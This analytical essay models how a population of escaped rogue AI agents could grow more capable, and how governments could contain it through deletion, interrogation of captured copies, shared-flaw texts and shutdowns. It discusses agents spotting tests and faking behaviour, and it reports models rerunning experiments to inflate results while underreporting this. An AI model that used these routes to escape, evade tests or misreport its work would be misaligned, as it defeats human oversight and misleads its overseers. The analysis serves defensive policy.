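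Secrecy also held the sect back. Its leaders trusted only a small circle with the work, and they had most of their sarin destroyed in January 1995, after a newspaper reported traces of it near their compound. In March, expecting a police raid, members rushed to make a small, impure batch and released it crudely on the Tokyo subway. They killed 13 people and injured thousands, but a larger and purer batch could have killed many more.

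Japanese police had mostly left the sect alone, so these limits did not come from containment. Some of them would apply to AI agents too. A rogue population that wanted a chemical weapon would still need a plant and people to work in it. For an attack that consists only of software, though, production means copying a file, and agents can gain new skills by downloading them.

### Four routes to a more capable population

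| Route | Computing power | Data | Skill | Could a hunted population follow it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching to a newer open-weight model | Enough to run the model | None | Little | Yes, soon after publication |
| Better tools and shared knowledge | Little | Records of past attempts | Ordinary programming | Yes |
| Further training of its own weights | A few chips for small changes, tens of thousands of chip-hours for large ones | Many tasks with checkable answers | Specialist engineering | Small changes, yes; large ones with difficulty |
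| Original research | Thousands of chip-hours for one modest project | Reliable tests of new methods | Research judgement | Hardly at all, so far |

Switching models is the easiest route because somebody else has already paid for the training. The agents download the new model, start instances of it and give them the old notes. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open-weight model scores about as well in cybersecurity as the best closed ones did six or seven months earlier. A rogue population could therefore stay roughly half a year behind the leading companies without doing any research, provided it could get enough chips to run the newest open models. It would also have to remove each new model's safety training, and the new model might not pursue the old one's goal.

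Better tools can make an AI much more capable without any change to its weights. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes a test in which the program around GPT-5.6 Sol discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and eventually dropped older actions from its record. When the program kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead, the model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it needed a sixth as much output. One rogue agent could find an improvement like this and send it to the rest as a small file.

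Agents have more trouble with the software that runs the models. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents failed 75% of complex coding tasks of this kind. But rogue agents can wait for other people to improve that software. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing power came to support about 1.8 times as much work by agents. If rogue agents got the same benefit, their carrying capacity would rise by about 80% without any new chips.

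Further training can make an existing model much more capable. Developers first train a model to predict text (pretraining), then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for successful attempts at tasks. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

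A rich population of rogue AIs could afford a serious training run. OpenRSI, an academic project that tests AI systems on model development, lists a sample task that trains a 122-billion-parameter Qwen model with reinforcement learning. One run takes 20,864 H100 GPU-hours, which would cost about $63,000 at an assumed $3 an hour. A thousand agents that each cleared $85 a week after rent could pay for it in a week, but they could not also spend that money on new copies.

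Keeping the chips is harder than paying for them. With 64 chips, the run would last about two weeks. Suppose the agents rent eight servers on separate accounts, and defenders find and close each account at a rate of 0.10 a week. The chance that all eight accounts last the whole run is then about 21%. At a rate of 0.45, it falls to about one in 1,000. The agents could save their progress and resume elsewhere, but each interruption would delay the run and add to its cost.

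They would also need good training tasks. Anthropic uses thousands of automatically scored tasks, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), and faulty scoring can teach a model to chase points instead of doing the task. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* describes an agent that handled such training from a fairly vague prompt, but it belonged to a company with all the necessary equipment. Lambert warned in a Cornell talk, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (2026), that the full version of this training is rapidly becoming less accessible because of the resources it takes. If well-funded open laboratories struggle to keep up, fugitive agents probably would too.

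### Can agents do original AI research?

A population that invented better training methods could in principle overtake everyone else. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether current models can invent such methods. The researchers chose a recent human invention, a training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. They gave two models that had never seen that technique 3,000 GPU-hours each, with no internet access, and asked them to invent a technique that beat a strong existing one.

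On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 35% of the human technique's gain. But it made training much slower, and it achieved only 15% when given about the same running time. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Claude Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

Both models also made their results look better than they were. When they got stuck, they repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a higher score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up barely mentioned them. A rogue population that did this would waste time on scarce chips and might adopt changes that did nothing.

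Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, still could not fully match the human technique even though it was probably in their training data, so coming up with the idea was only part of the difficulty.

Other tests had similar results. Prime Intellect, which develops open models, ran a research competition between agents. It found that none of them produced a fundamentally new method, although the better models chose and ran their experiments much more carefully. In CRUX, a Princeton project described by MINT Research, human researchers rejected the papers agents wrote.

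These tests are weak evidence about next year. Owen and Bye call recent progress exceptionally fast, and AI already does much of the routine work in research. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's software as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Outsiders can't easily check how much this speeds up research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative.

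Even if agents become good researchers, they will need computers for their experiments. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that progress in algorithms depends on investment in computing power, so its model rules out a runaway in which software improves itself without more hardware. If that assumption is roughly right, a hunted population would be at a greater disadvantage in original research than on any other route to self-improvement.

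### The falling cost of a given ability

Other people's research makes every route cheaper. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put different tests of AI on a single scale and estimated how quickly algorithms improve. Their estimate is that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls about sixfold a year. If a model costs *C*<sub>0</sub> operations to train today, an equally able one will cost

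$$C(t) = \frac{C_0}{6^t}$$

after *t* years. The table applies this to a model that takes 10<sup>25</sup> operations. It assumes that an H100 chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second and rents for $3 an hour.

| Years from now | Operations | H100-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10<sup>25</sup> | 6.9 million | $21 million |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 1.2 million | $3.5 million |
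| 2 | 2.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 190,000 | $580,000 |

With 1,000 chips, the training would take more than nine months now but about eight days in two years. Only those with the new methods could train this much faster, and the leading companies keep many of their methods secret. A rogue population would benefit from these methods mainly by downloading models from developers who had used them.

The sixfold figure could be well off. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that the computing power needed to match an ability some model already has falls 16-fold to 60-fold a year. Matching existing abilities is what a rogue population would be trying to do. A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, drive the result, because their developers used enormous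 amounts of computing power to make up for inefficient methods. Without them, the commenter expected an answer close to earlier estimates, such as the threefold figure that the post cites from 2024. After two years, the 10<sup>25</sup> operations would fall to 1.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> at threefold a year, or to 2.8 × 10<sup>21</sup> at 60-fold.

Small training runs may also benefit less than large ones from better algorithms. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) describes an illustrative method that saves 10% in a run of 10<sup>20</sup> operations but makes a run of 10<sup>25</sup> four times as efficient. Davidson doubts that this difference slows the companies much, but it would matter more to agents that could never carry out the large run.

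On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, presented evidence that training compute is a poor guide to a model's ability. He wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026) that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in what models can do. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, including some that were the most capable of their time. Kaplan still called computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies also need it for experiments and for producing training data.

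The next day on LessWrong, backslashN (2026) pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform* that this is a problem for governments that plan to find dangerous projects by watching large computing clusters. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Kaplan was describing most of the models, so the strongest may have used more computing power. Nesov guesses that matching Claude Fable 5 would still take about 10<sup>26</sup> operations, even with this year's new methods. At the prices in the table, that would cost about $210 million, roughly a year's income for the rogue population that METR imagined. Waiting for somebody to publish an equally good model would be far cheaper.

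### More dangerous without being more numerous

Suppose defenders hold a rogue population at 1,000 agents, and each agent tries to break into one well-defended company a week. If 0.1% of attempts succeed, the population manages about one break-in a week. Then a better open-weight model is released, the agents switch to it, and 2% of attempts succeed. A government that counted only agents would see no change, but the population would now manage about 20 break-ins a week, and some of the new victims may be companies that no earlier model could have broken into.

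Militant groups can improve too, as Hamas did with its missiles, but their members have to learn new skills one by one. AI agents can all switch to a new model within hours. Officials might also misjudge what the new model can do. METR's evaluators (Kinniment and colleagues) warn that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve.

A more capable population may soon grow. In the copying model, with a carrying capacity of 10,000, suppose the removal rate is fixed at 0.45 a week and the replacement rate starts at 0.3. The agents can't sustain themselves, and ten new escapes a week keep only about 66 running. Now suppose better models double the replacement rate over a year. The replacement rate passes the removal rate after seven months. By the end of the year it is 0.6, and the population is growing toward about 2,570, even though the defenders are working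 as hard as before.

If the defenders' removal rate had also doubled, the agents would still be unable to sustain themselves. Constant pressure therefore becomes less effective as the agents improve, so the policy depends on how quickly the defenders improve.

### Would a rogue population fall behind?

One good reason to expect the defenders to improve faster is that they have far more computing power. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on it in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You of Epoch AI in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. At that rate, it would spend close to $40 billion a year, about 200 times the $200 million that rogue agents might earn annually from fraud at the low end of METR's estimate.

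AI companies also have stronger models than rogue agents, and get them earlier. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's best internal model in November scored 186.3 on the company's index, compared with 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, its best released model. A company can use such a model to find flaws in common software, warn the makers and help write fixes before any rogue agent has an equally good model. If AI speeds up AI research, most of the benefit should go to whoever starts with the most chips and the best models.

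The lead may even be growing. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on Epoch's capability index rose almost twice as fast in the two years to late 2025 as in the two years before. When progress is faster, a six-month lag means a bigger difference in ability. Evidence from ordinary cybercrime is also somewhat encouraging. In an earlier issue of *The Epoch Brief*, Stewart (2026) points to data showing that cyber incidents have been flat since the release of Fable 5, although the data covered only about four months.

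Given this argument, a rogue population probably would not overtake the leading companies on its own. But its agents would mostly attack hospitals, town councils and small firms. The best models protect these organizations only if somebody gives them access to the models and they act on what the models find.

Much then depends on how fast people fix flaws compared with how fast AI finds them. Suppose a software maker receives 100 reports of flaws a month and can repair 60. After a year it has 480 unrepaired flaws, and a model that is better at finding them only makes the backlog grow faster. A model that also writes and tests repairs would help, but customers still have to install them. If a company's model finds a serious flaw six months before any open-weight model could, and 95% of 10,000 affected organisations install the repair in that time, 500 remain exposed. If only 60% install it,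 4,000 do. Publishing a repair can also end the head start, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw.

The lead could also disappear if somebody stole the weights of a leading company's best model and released them. It could shrink if the leading companies slow down to work on safety. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has postponed the pretraining of the company's next leading model by at least six weeks to work on safety and on protecting its weights. If the developers of open-weight models do not slow down too, rogue agents will catch up a little, but the delay may still be worthwhile, especially if it makes a theft or an escape less likely.

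Software can't repair the damage from some attacks. Defenders might need years to develop and distribute a vaccine against a new disense, or to replace damaged equipment in a power grid, so a six-month lead in AI may help them very little. A rogue AI population could therefore stay far behind its opponents and still become capable of an unbearable attack.

### Small attacks and very large ones

A government that tolerates a threat accepts its small attacks and bets against a large one. If the group makes *n* small attacks a year that each cost *h*, and has a yearly chance *p* of making one that costs *L*, the expected harm in a year is

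$$E = nh + pL.$$

In an invented example, a rogue population makes 200 small attacks a year that cost $1 million each, and there is a 0.5% chance each year of an attack that costs $200 billion. The small attacks cost $200 million a year. The large one costs an average of $1 billion a year, five times as much, even though it doesn't happen in most decades.

Nobody knows *p*, but an official doesn't need a precise value. With these numbers, the large attack is the bigger concern whenever its chance is above 0.1% a year, and it is often easier to judge whether a risk is above some level than to estimate it exactly. This helps answer the fair criticism that an official could justify any policy by choosing a frightening value.

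The effect of ordinary pressure depends on whether reducing the number of agents makes the large attack less likely. If the chance of that attack is proportional to the number of agents, halving the population halves both kinds of harm and saves $600 million a year. If a few dozen agents could carry it out, halving the population saves only the $100 million from small attacks. The government would then do better to protect the few targets whose loss it could not bear, since cutting the chance of the large attack from 0.5% to 0.4% would save $200 million.

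Tolerating a rogue AI population becomes riskier as its models improve. If the yearly chance of a large attack stays at 0.5%, the chance of at least one in five years is about 2.5%. If the yearly chance starts at 0.5% and doubles every year, the five-year chance is about 15%.

Ten years without a large attack is weak evidence that the risk is low. If the chance of such an attack were 0.5% a year, a government would get through ten years without one about 95% of the time. If the chance were 5% a year, with an expected loss of $10 billion a year, the government would still do so about 60% of the time, and its officials would probably believe that the policy was working.

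## Weaknesses that copies have and militants do not

Some differences between software and people favour the defenders. Force against militants can produce more militants, a problem that a state fighting rogue AI agents would largely avoid. A captured militant may refuse to talk, but the state might be able to get information from a captured AI agent even if it refused. The state could also exploit the flaws that copies of one model share.

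### Killings, arrests and recruitment

The best-known evidence that killing militants can backfire comes from Palestinian suicide bombings in Israel. *What Happened to Suicide Bombings in Israel?* (Kaplan, Mintz and colleagues, 2005) covers three years of attacks, which increased until March 2002 and then fell steeply until the end of 2003. Its model links the rate of bombings to a "terror stock", the number of people available to plan and carry them out. Recruitment increases this number, and Israel tried to reduce it through arrests and targeted killings. The researchers had no count of these people, so they estimated recruitment from the pattern of attacks.

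In the fitted model, killing suspected terrorists led to so many new recruits that bombings increased. The researchers were surprised to find no such association between Palestinian civilian deaths and recruitment. Israel's actions still reduced bombings over the period, which Kaplan and colleagues attribute more to preventive arrests than to killings. *Tactical Prevention of Suicide Bombings in Israel* (2006), by Kaplan, Mintz and Mishal, found the same contrast between arrests and killings using a different type of model.

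Backlash is easy to add to the formula for steady recruitment. If a group gains *R* recruits a month, loses a share *m* of its members, of which *k* is due to killings, and gains *h* extra recruits for each killing, it settles at

$$N = \frac{R}{m - hk}.$$

The imaginary group of 2,000 gains 100 recruits and loses 5% of its members a month. If killings account for two of those five percentage points and each killing brings in one extra recruit, the group levels off at about 3,300, the same as if the state killed nobody and only made arrests. If each killing brings in two, the group grows to 10,000.

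In the stock model, all members are alike and more members means more attacks. Kirchofer (2016) objects to both assumptions in *Targeted Killings and Compellence*. Hamas carried out far fewer attacks in 2016 than in the early 2000s, and he denies that a shortage of militants was the reason. Researchers using the model might also mistake revenge attacks by existing members for evidence of recruitment.

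Other studies of the same conflict reached different results. Hafez and Hatfield (2006), in *Do Targeted Assassinations Work?*, found that targeted killings neither raised nor lowered violence. Jaeger and Paserman (2009), in *The Shape of Things to Come?*, found that fewer Israelis died in the week after a targeted killing. Deaths fell most in attacks by people from the district where the killing took place, which suggests that the killing disrupted the local group. Attempted bombings rose when Israel went from no targeted killings a month to one or two, but fell when it carried out more.

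Newer evidence comes from 420 American drone strikes in Pakistan between 2006 and 2016. Mahmood and Jetter (2023), in *Gone with the wind*, used wind to isolate the strikes' effect on terrorism, since strong gusts make strikes less likely but should have little other influence on terrorism. They estimate that the strikes caused up to 19% of all terrorist attacks in Pakistan in those years. Haddad, Hennicke and colleagues (2023), in *Comment on "Gone with the Wind"*, reproduced the results but found that the link between wind and strikes became much weaker once they allowed for differences between years. Backlash is probably real in some campaigns, but its size is uncertain.

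A deleted agent has no brothers or neighbours to take its place. The other copies may hide better afterwards, but that doesn't require a sense of grievance. Human sympathisers might react, however. When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model in August 2025, so many users complained that the company restored it for paying customers within days. A rogue agent that robbed hospitals would attract less sympathy, but anyone who objected to its deletion could launch new agents from an open-weight model.

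Even a small human backlash matters when defenders remove agents only slightly faster than they are replaced. With a removal rate of 0.55 a week, a replacement rate of 0.5 and 10 escapes a week, the rogue population settles near 170. If one in 20 deletions prompts somebody to launch another agent, the population settles near 280. If one in ten does, it settles at 500, but that requires about 27 protest launches a week, which seems unlikely unless the agents' cause becomes popular.

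### Questioning a captured copy

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that players in RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise wanted to capture copies of the rogue AI and study them. A seized server could give investigators the agent's weights, instructions, notes and passwords. If they copied the machine's temporary memory before cutting the power, they would also have what the agent was working on.

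They could then restart the agent from the same saved state as often as they liked. Each restored copy would remember nothing of earlier tests, whereas a prisoner remembers earlier interrogations and may work out from them what the police know.

A captured agent still has its own instructions and notes, so offering it money or computing time would reveal more about its aims than making the same offers to a laboratory copy. Investigators could look for weaknesses by setting up fake servers and recording which ones it attacks and which alarms it misses. Police can't rehearse a raid on the person they are about to arrest, but investigators could predict how the agent would respond to a crackdown by closing one of its simulated accounts and seeing whether it moves, makes more copies or attacks the host.

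Repetition also reveals rare behaviour. If an agent attacks the host 1% of the time when an account is closed, 300 runs have a 95% chance of showing this at least once. If it does so once in 10,000 times, investigators need about 30,000 runs for the same chance. That many runs would be practical for a short test, but not if each one occupied a chip for a day.

However, an agent that suspects a test may mislead the investigators, because its answers could affect the other copies. It might act harmless so that the government leaves those copies alone, or fake a weakness so that defenders prepare for the wrong thing. It could find many clues that it is being tested, such as passwords that no longer work, websites that never change or partners who don't reply. Connecting the test to the real internet would make it more convincing but could let the agent escape again.

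Repeating a test doesn't help if every version contains the same clue that it is a test. Suppose investigators think there is an even chance that a copy is hostile, and that a hostile copy spots a test 80% of the time and behaves well, but misbehaves otherwise. After ten clean results, the probability that the copy is hostile falls to about 10% if its chances of spotting each test are independent. If the tests share a clue, so that it spots either all ten or none, the probability falls only to 44%. Investigators should therefore vary the setting as much as they can. They can also examine the model's internal calculations, which has no equivalent with a prisoner, although researchers still understand these calculations poorly.

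What investigators learn may soon be out of date. Other copies have different notes, and the population may switch to another model or change its passwords when an agent goes missing. Even then, they would know more about the agents' abilities than they usually know about a militant group's.

### One flaw in every copy

In 1970, a fungus destroyed about 15% of the maize crop in the United States. Most of the country's maize shared a trait that made hybrid seed cheaper to produce but also made the plants vulnerable to the fungus. Identical copies of software can also fail together. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

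Copies in a rogue population that ran on one model could fail in similar ways. Some piece of text might make one copy abandon its task or reveal its instructions, and it would probably have the same effect on most other copies that read it. Copies might also give themselves away by running the same unusual series of commands whenever they set up a new server, which hosting companies could search for. Militants share habits too, but a trick that fools one of them is much less likely to fool nearly all the others.

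Suppose defenders plant such a text where all the agents will read it, and it stops 95% of a population that has settled at 8,000. At a replacement rate of 0.5 and a removal rate of 0.10, the remaining 400 need a little over seven weeks to grow back to 4,000. The same text should work again if those 400 survived by luck, but if they survived because somebody had retrained them, their descendants will be resistant too.

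Running agents on different models also protects a population. If a tenth of the 8,000 agents run on a second model without the flaw, at least 800 survive, and the population recovers to half its former size within five and a half weeks. Nearly all the agents then run on the second model, so the defenders have to find a new flaw.

This kind of resistance can arise without any planning. Suppose nine-tenths of the agents are easy to detect and have a removal rate of 0.40 a week, while the rest have modified tools and a removal rate of 0.10. If both kinds copy themselves equally fast, the harder kind makes up about 70% of the population after ten weeks. Steady pressure therefore breeds agents that are harder to find. (Police pressure on gangs can do the same, but much more slowly.)

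A population of varied agents might be harder to destroy all at once but worse at large joint projects such as the July attack on Hugging Face, which nearly identical agents carried out.

Defenders would also have to decide when to exploit a flaw that the copies share. Using it against a few agents could warn the others, since they can pass on a description of the attack in seconds. It may be better to save the flaw for an emergency and use it against all the agents at once, although it could become useless if the agents change models first. Defenders have a similar weakness because thousands of hospitals and companies run the same software, so an agent that finds one unpatched flaw can try it on all of them.

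### Law and the moral status of AI

States that kill or detain militants face legal limits. In the United States, a 1981 executive order still bans government employees from taking part in assassination, although Jaeger and Paserman point out that it never defines the word. Prisoners also have rights, and courts may release people whom the police consider dangerous. The law gives an AI agent no comparable protection, so a government could delete one without a trial.

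Deleting a rogue agent may be easier to justify than entering the computer it runs on, because the computer has a legal owner and may be in another country. In April 2021 the US Justice Department announced that the FBI, with a court's permission, had removed hackers' software from hundreds of privately owned computers in the United States. To do the same abroad, a government would need the other country's help or would risk breaking its laws.

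Philosophers disagree about whether AI systems could have experiences or interests, and about what deletion would take from them if they did. If each instance matters separately, deleting 99% of 8,000 agents in a day would be morally grave. If only the model matters, little may be lost as long as one copy of the weights survives. Testing could be worse than deletion, since investigators might put a captured copy through thousands of distressing simulations. Nobody has shown that this concern is mistaken, though many people will find it absurd.

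A government could cheaply reduce the moral risk of destroying agents by storing them instead. It would need to keep one copy of each model's weights and a small file of notes for each agent. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models, partly because of uncertainty about their moral status. Stored agents would need good security, because a thief could restart them.

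### Machines that other people need

Militants often live among civilians, who suffer when the state attacks. Nearly 40% of the Palestinians who died in Israel's targeted killings from 2000 through 2008 were not the intended targets, according to figures Jaeger and Paserman cite. Rogue agents would run on servers and networks that hospitals, banks and the defenders also depend on.

A hosting company that can identify a rogue agent's account can close it without harming anyone else. If the company knows only that one of the 20 customers on a machine is a rogue agent, it could switch off the whole machine, but removing 1,000 agents this way would interrupt service for up to 19,000 other customers. The company can usually restore service, but even a short interruption at a hospital may kill patients.

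*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers far more drastic measures that the United States could take, alone and at short notice, against an AI system that had spread around the world and threatened the survival of humanity or the US government. It examines electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions, a global internet shutdown and specialised AI tools.

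A nuclear warhead detonated high above the Earth produces an electromagnetic pulse that can burn out electronics. At its peak of 50,000 volts per metre, the pulse puts 500 volts across an antenna one centimetre long. A windowless building with metal siding cuts the field tenfold, leaving about 50 volts across the same antenna. The large data centres where agents are most likely to run may therefore be fairly well protected, but the power grid's long cables are exposed.

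The strongest effects also cover only about 100,000 square kilometres per explosion. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and a tenth of the world's land about 150. Other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear war. If the AI system had backups or shielded robots, the attack might do more damage to humanity's defence than to the system.

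Shutting down the internet would do less physical damage, but there is no central switch. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to exchange routes for data, and no single party controls it. To shut the internet down, the United States would have to control nearly all of the largest networks, most of which are probably based abroad.

The domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses, looks easier to disable. Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers, and nine of those organisations have their headquarters in the United States. If all the root servers went down, stored records would keep many websites reachable for a while, though most lookups would probably fail after a day. But the agents could save the numerical addresses in advance and carry on without the system.

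Cutting cables would be slower but harder for the agents to get round. More than 1,500 exchange points and 600 undersea cables, some still planned, connect the world's networks. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and key groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private connections would remain. Any of these shutdowns would at best stop the agents from spreading and coordinating. People would still have to find and remove the agents, and would have to organise that work without the internet.

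Vermeer thinks specialised AI is relatively more likely to work, although he calls the idea highly speculative. One version, "digital vermin", would copy itself onto the machines running the rogue agents and use up the computing power there. Another, "hunter/killer AI", would find and delete the agents. It would need to be as good at hacking as its targets and adapt as they did, but with that much freedom it might itself escape control. Limiting its behaviour would make it safer but might make it too weak. Its main advantage would be access to whole data centres, while the rogue agents would have to steal or rent computing power.

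In 2003 the Welchia worm spread across the internet, deleting another worm called Blaster and installing Microsoft's patch for the flaw that both worms exploited. It produced so much traffic that it disrupted many of the networks it was supposed to protect.

AI companies are also building emergency shutdown systems, but Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

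A government managing a weak population would have no reason to use Vermeer's global options, and would instead use local measures he leaves out, such as cutting power to a data centre or isolating part of a network. His analysis is still relevant to how large a population the government should tolerate. A state that stops tolerating a militant group may be able to destroy it, as Sri Lanka did, though with terrible loss of life. If the last resort against rogue agents probably wouldn't work, the government has to act long before the population is large enough to require it.

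### Finding out who attacked

A government has to know what it is fighting before it can choose any of these responses. RAND ran its exercise four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. About 50 people played senior US officials advising the president. A third of them were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

In the first half of the game, a cyberattack took over vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. If China was responsible, the players thought the attack was an act of war that called for military moves around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. Against a rogue AI, they would need China's help to lock down networks within days, and they could hardly cooperate that closely with China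 while preparing to fight it.

In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that AI agents acting on their own had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading worldwide and taking control of factories, and their motives were unknown. In every run, the players wanted to strike back but didn't know how. They asked for rules of engagement, a secure way to talk to one another and a back channel to China, all of which would be easier to arrange before a crisis. They disagreed about whether the public should destroy dangerous machines, because people might wreck equipment needed for the response.

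The exercise shows what informed people would ask for under pressure, but not whether their choices would work. Smith and colleagues also chose a scenario in which attribution was bound to matter, though it seems likely to be a problem in practice too. Terrorist groups often claim their attacks because they want an audience, whereas an agent trying to earn money has good reason to stay anonymous.

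The players found some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised. Other decisions would depend on evidence that takes time to gather. Seized weights might show which model an agent runs on, but if the model is open-weight, anyone could have launched it. A government that tolerated a rogue population would make it harder to identify who was responsible, because other states could pass off their own attacks as the work of rogue agents.
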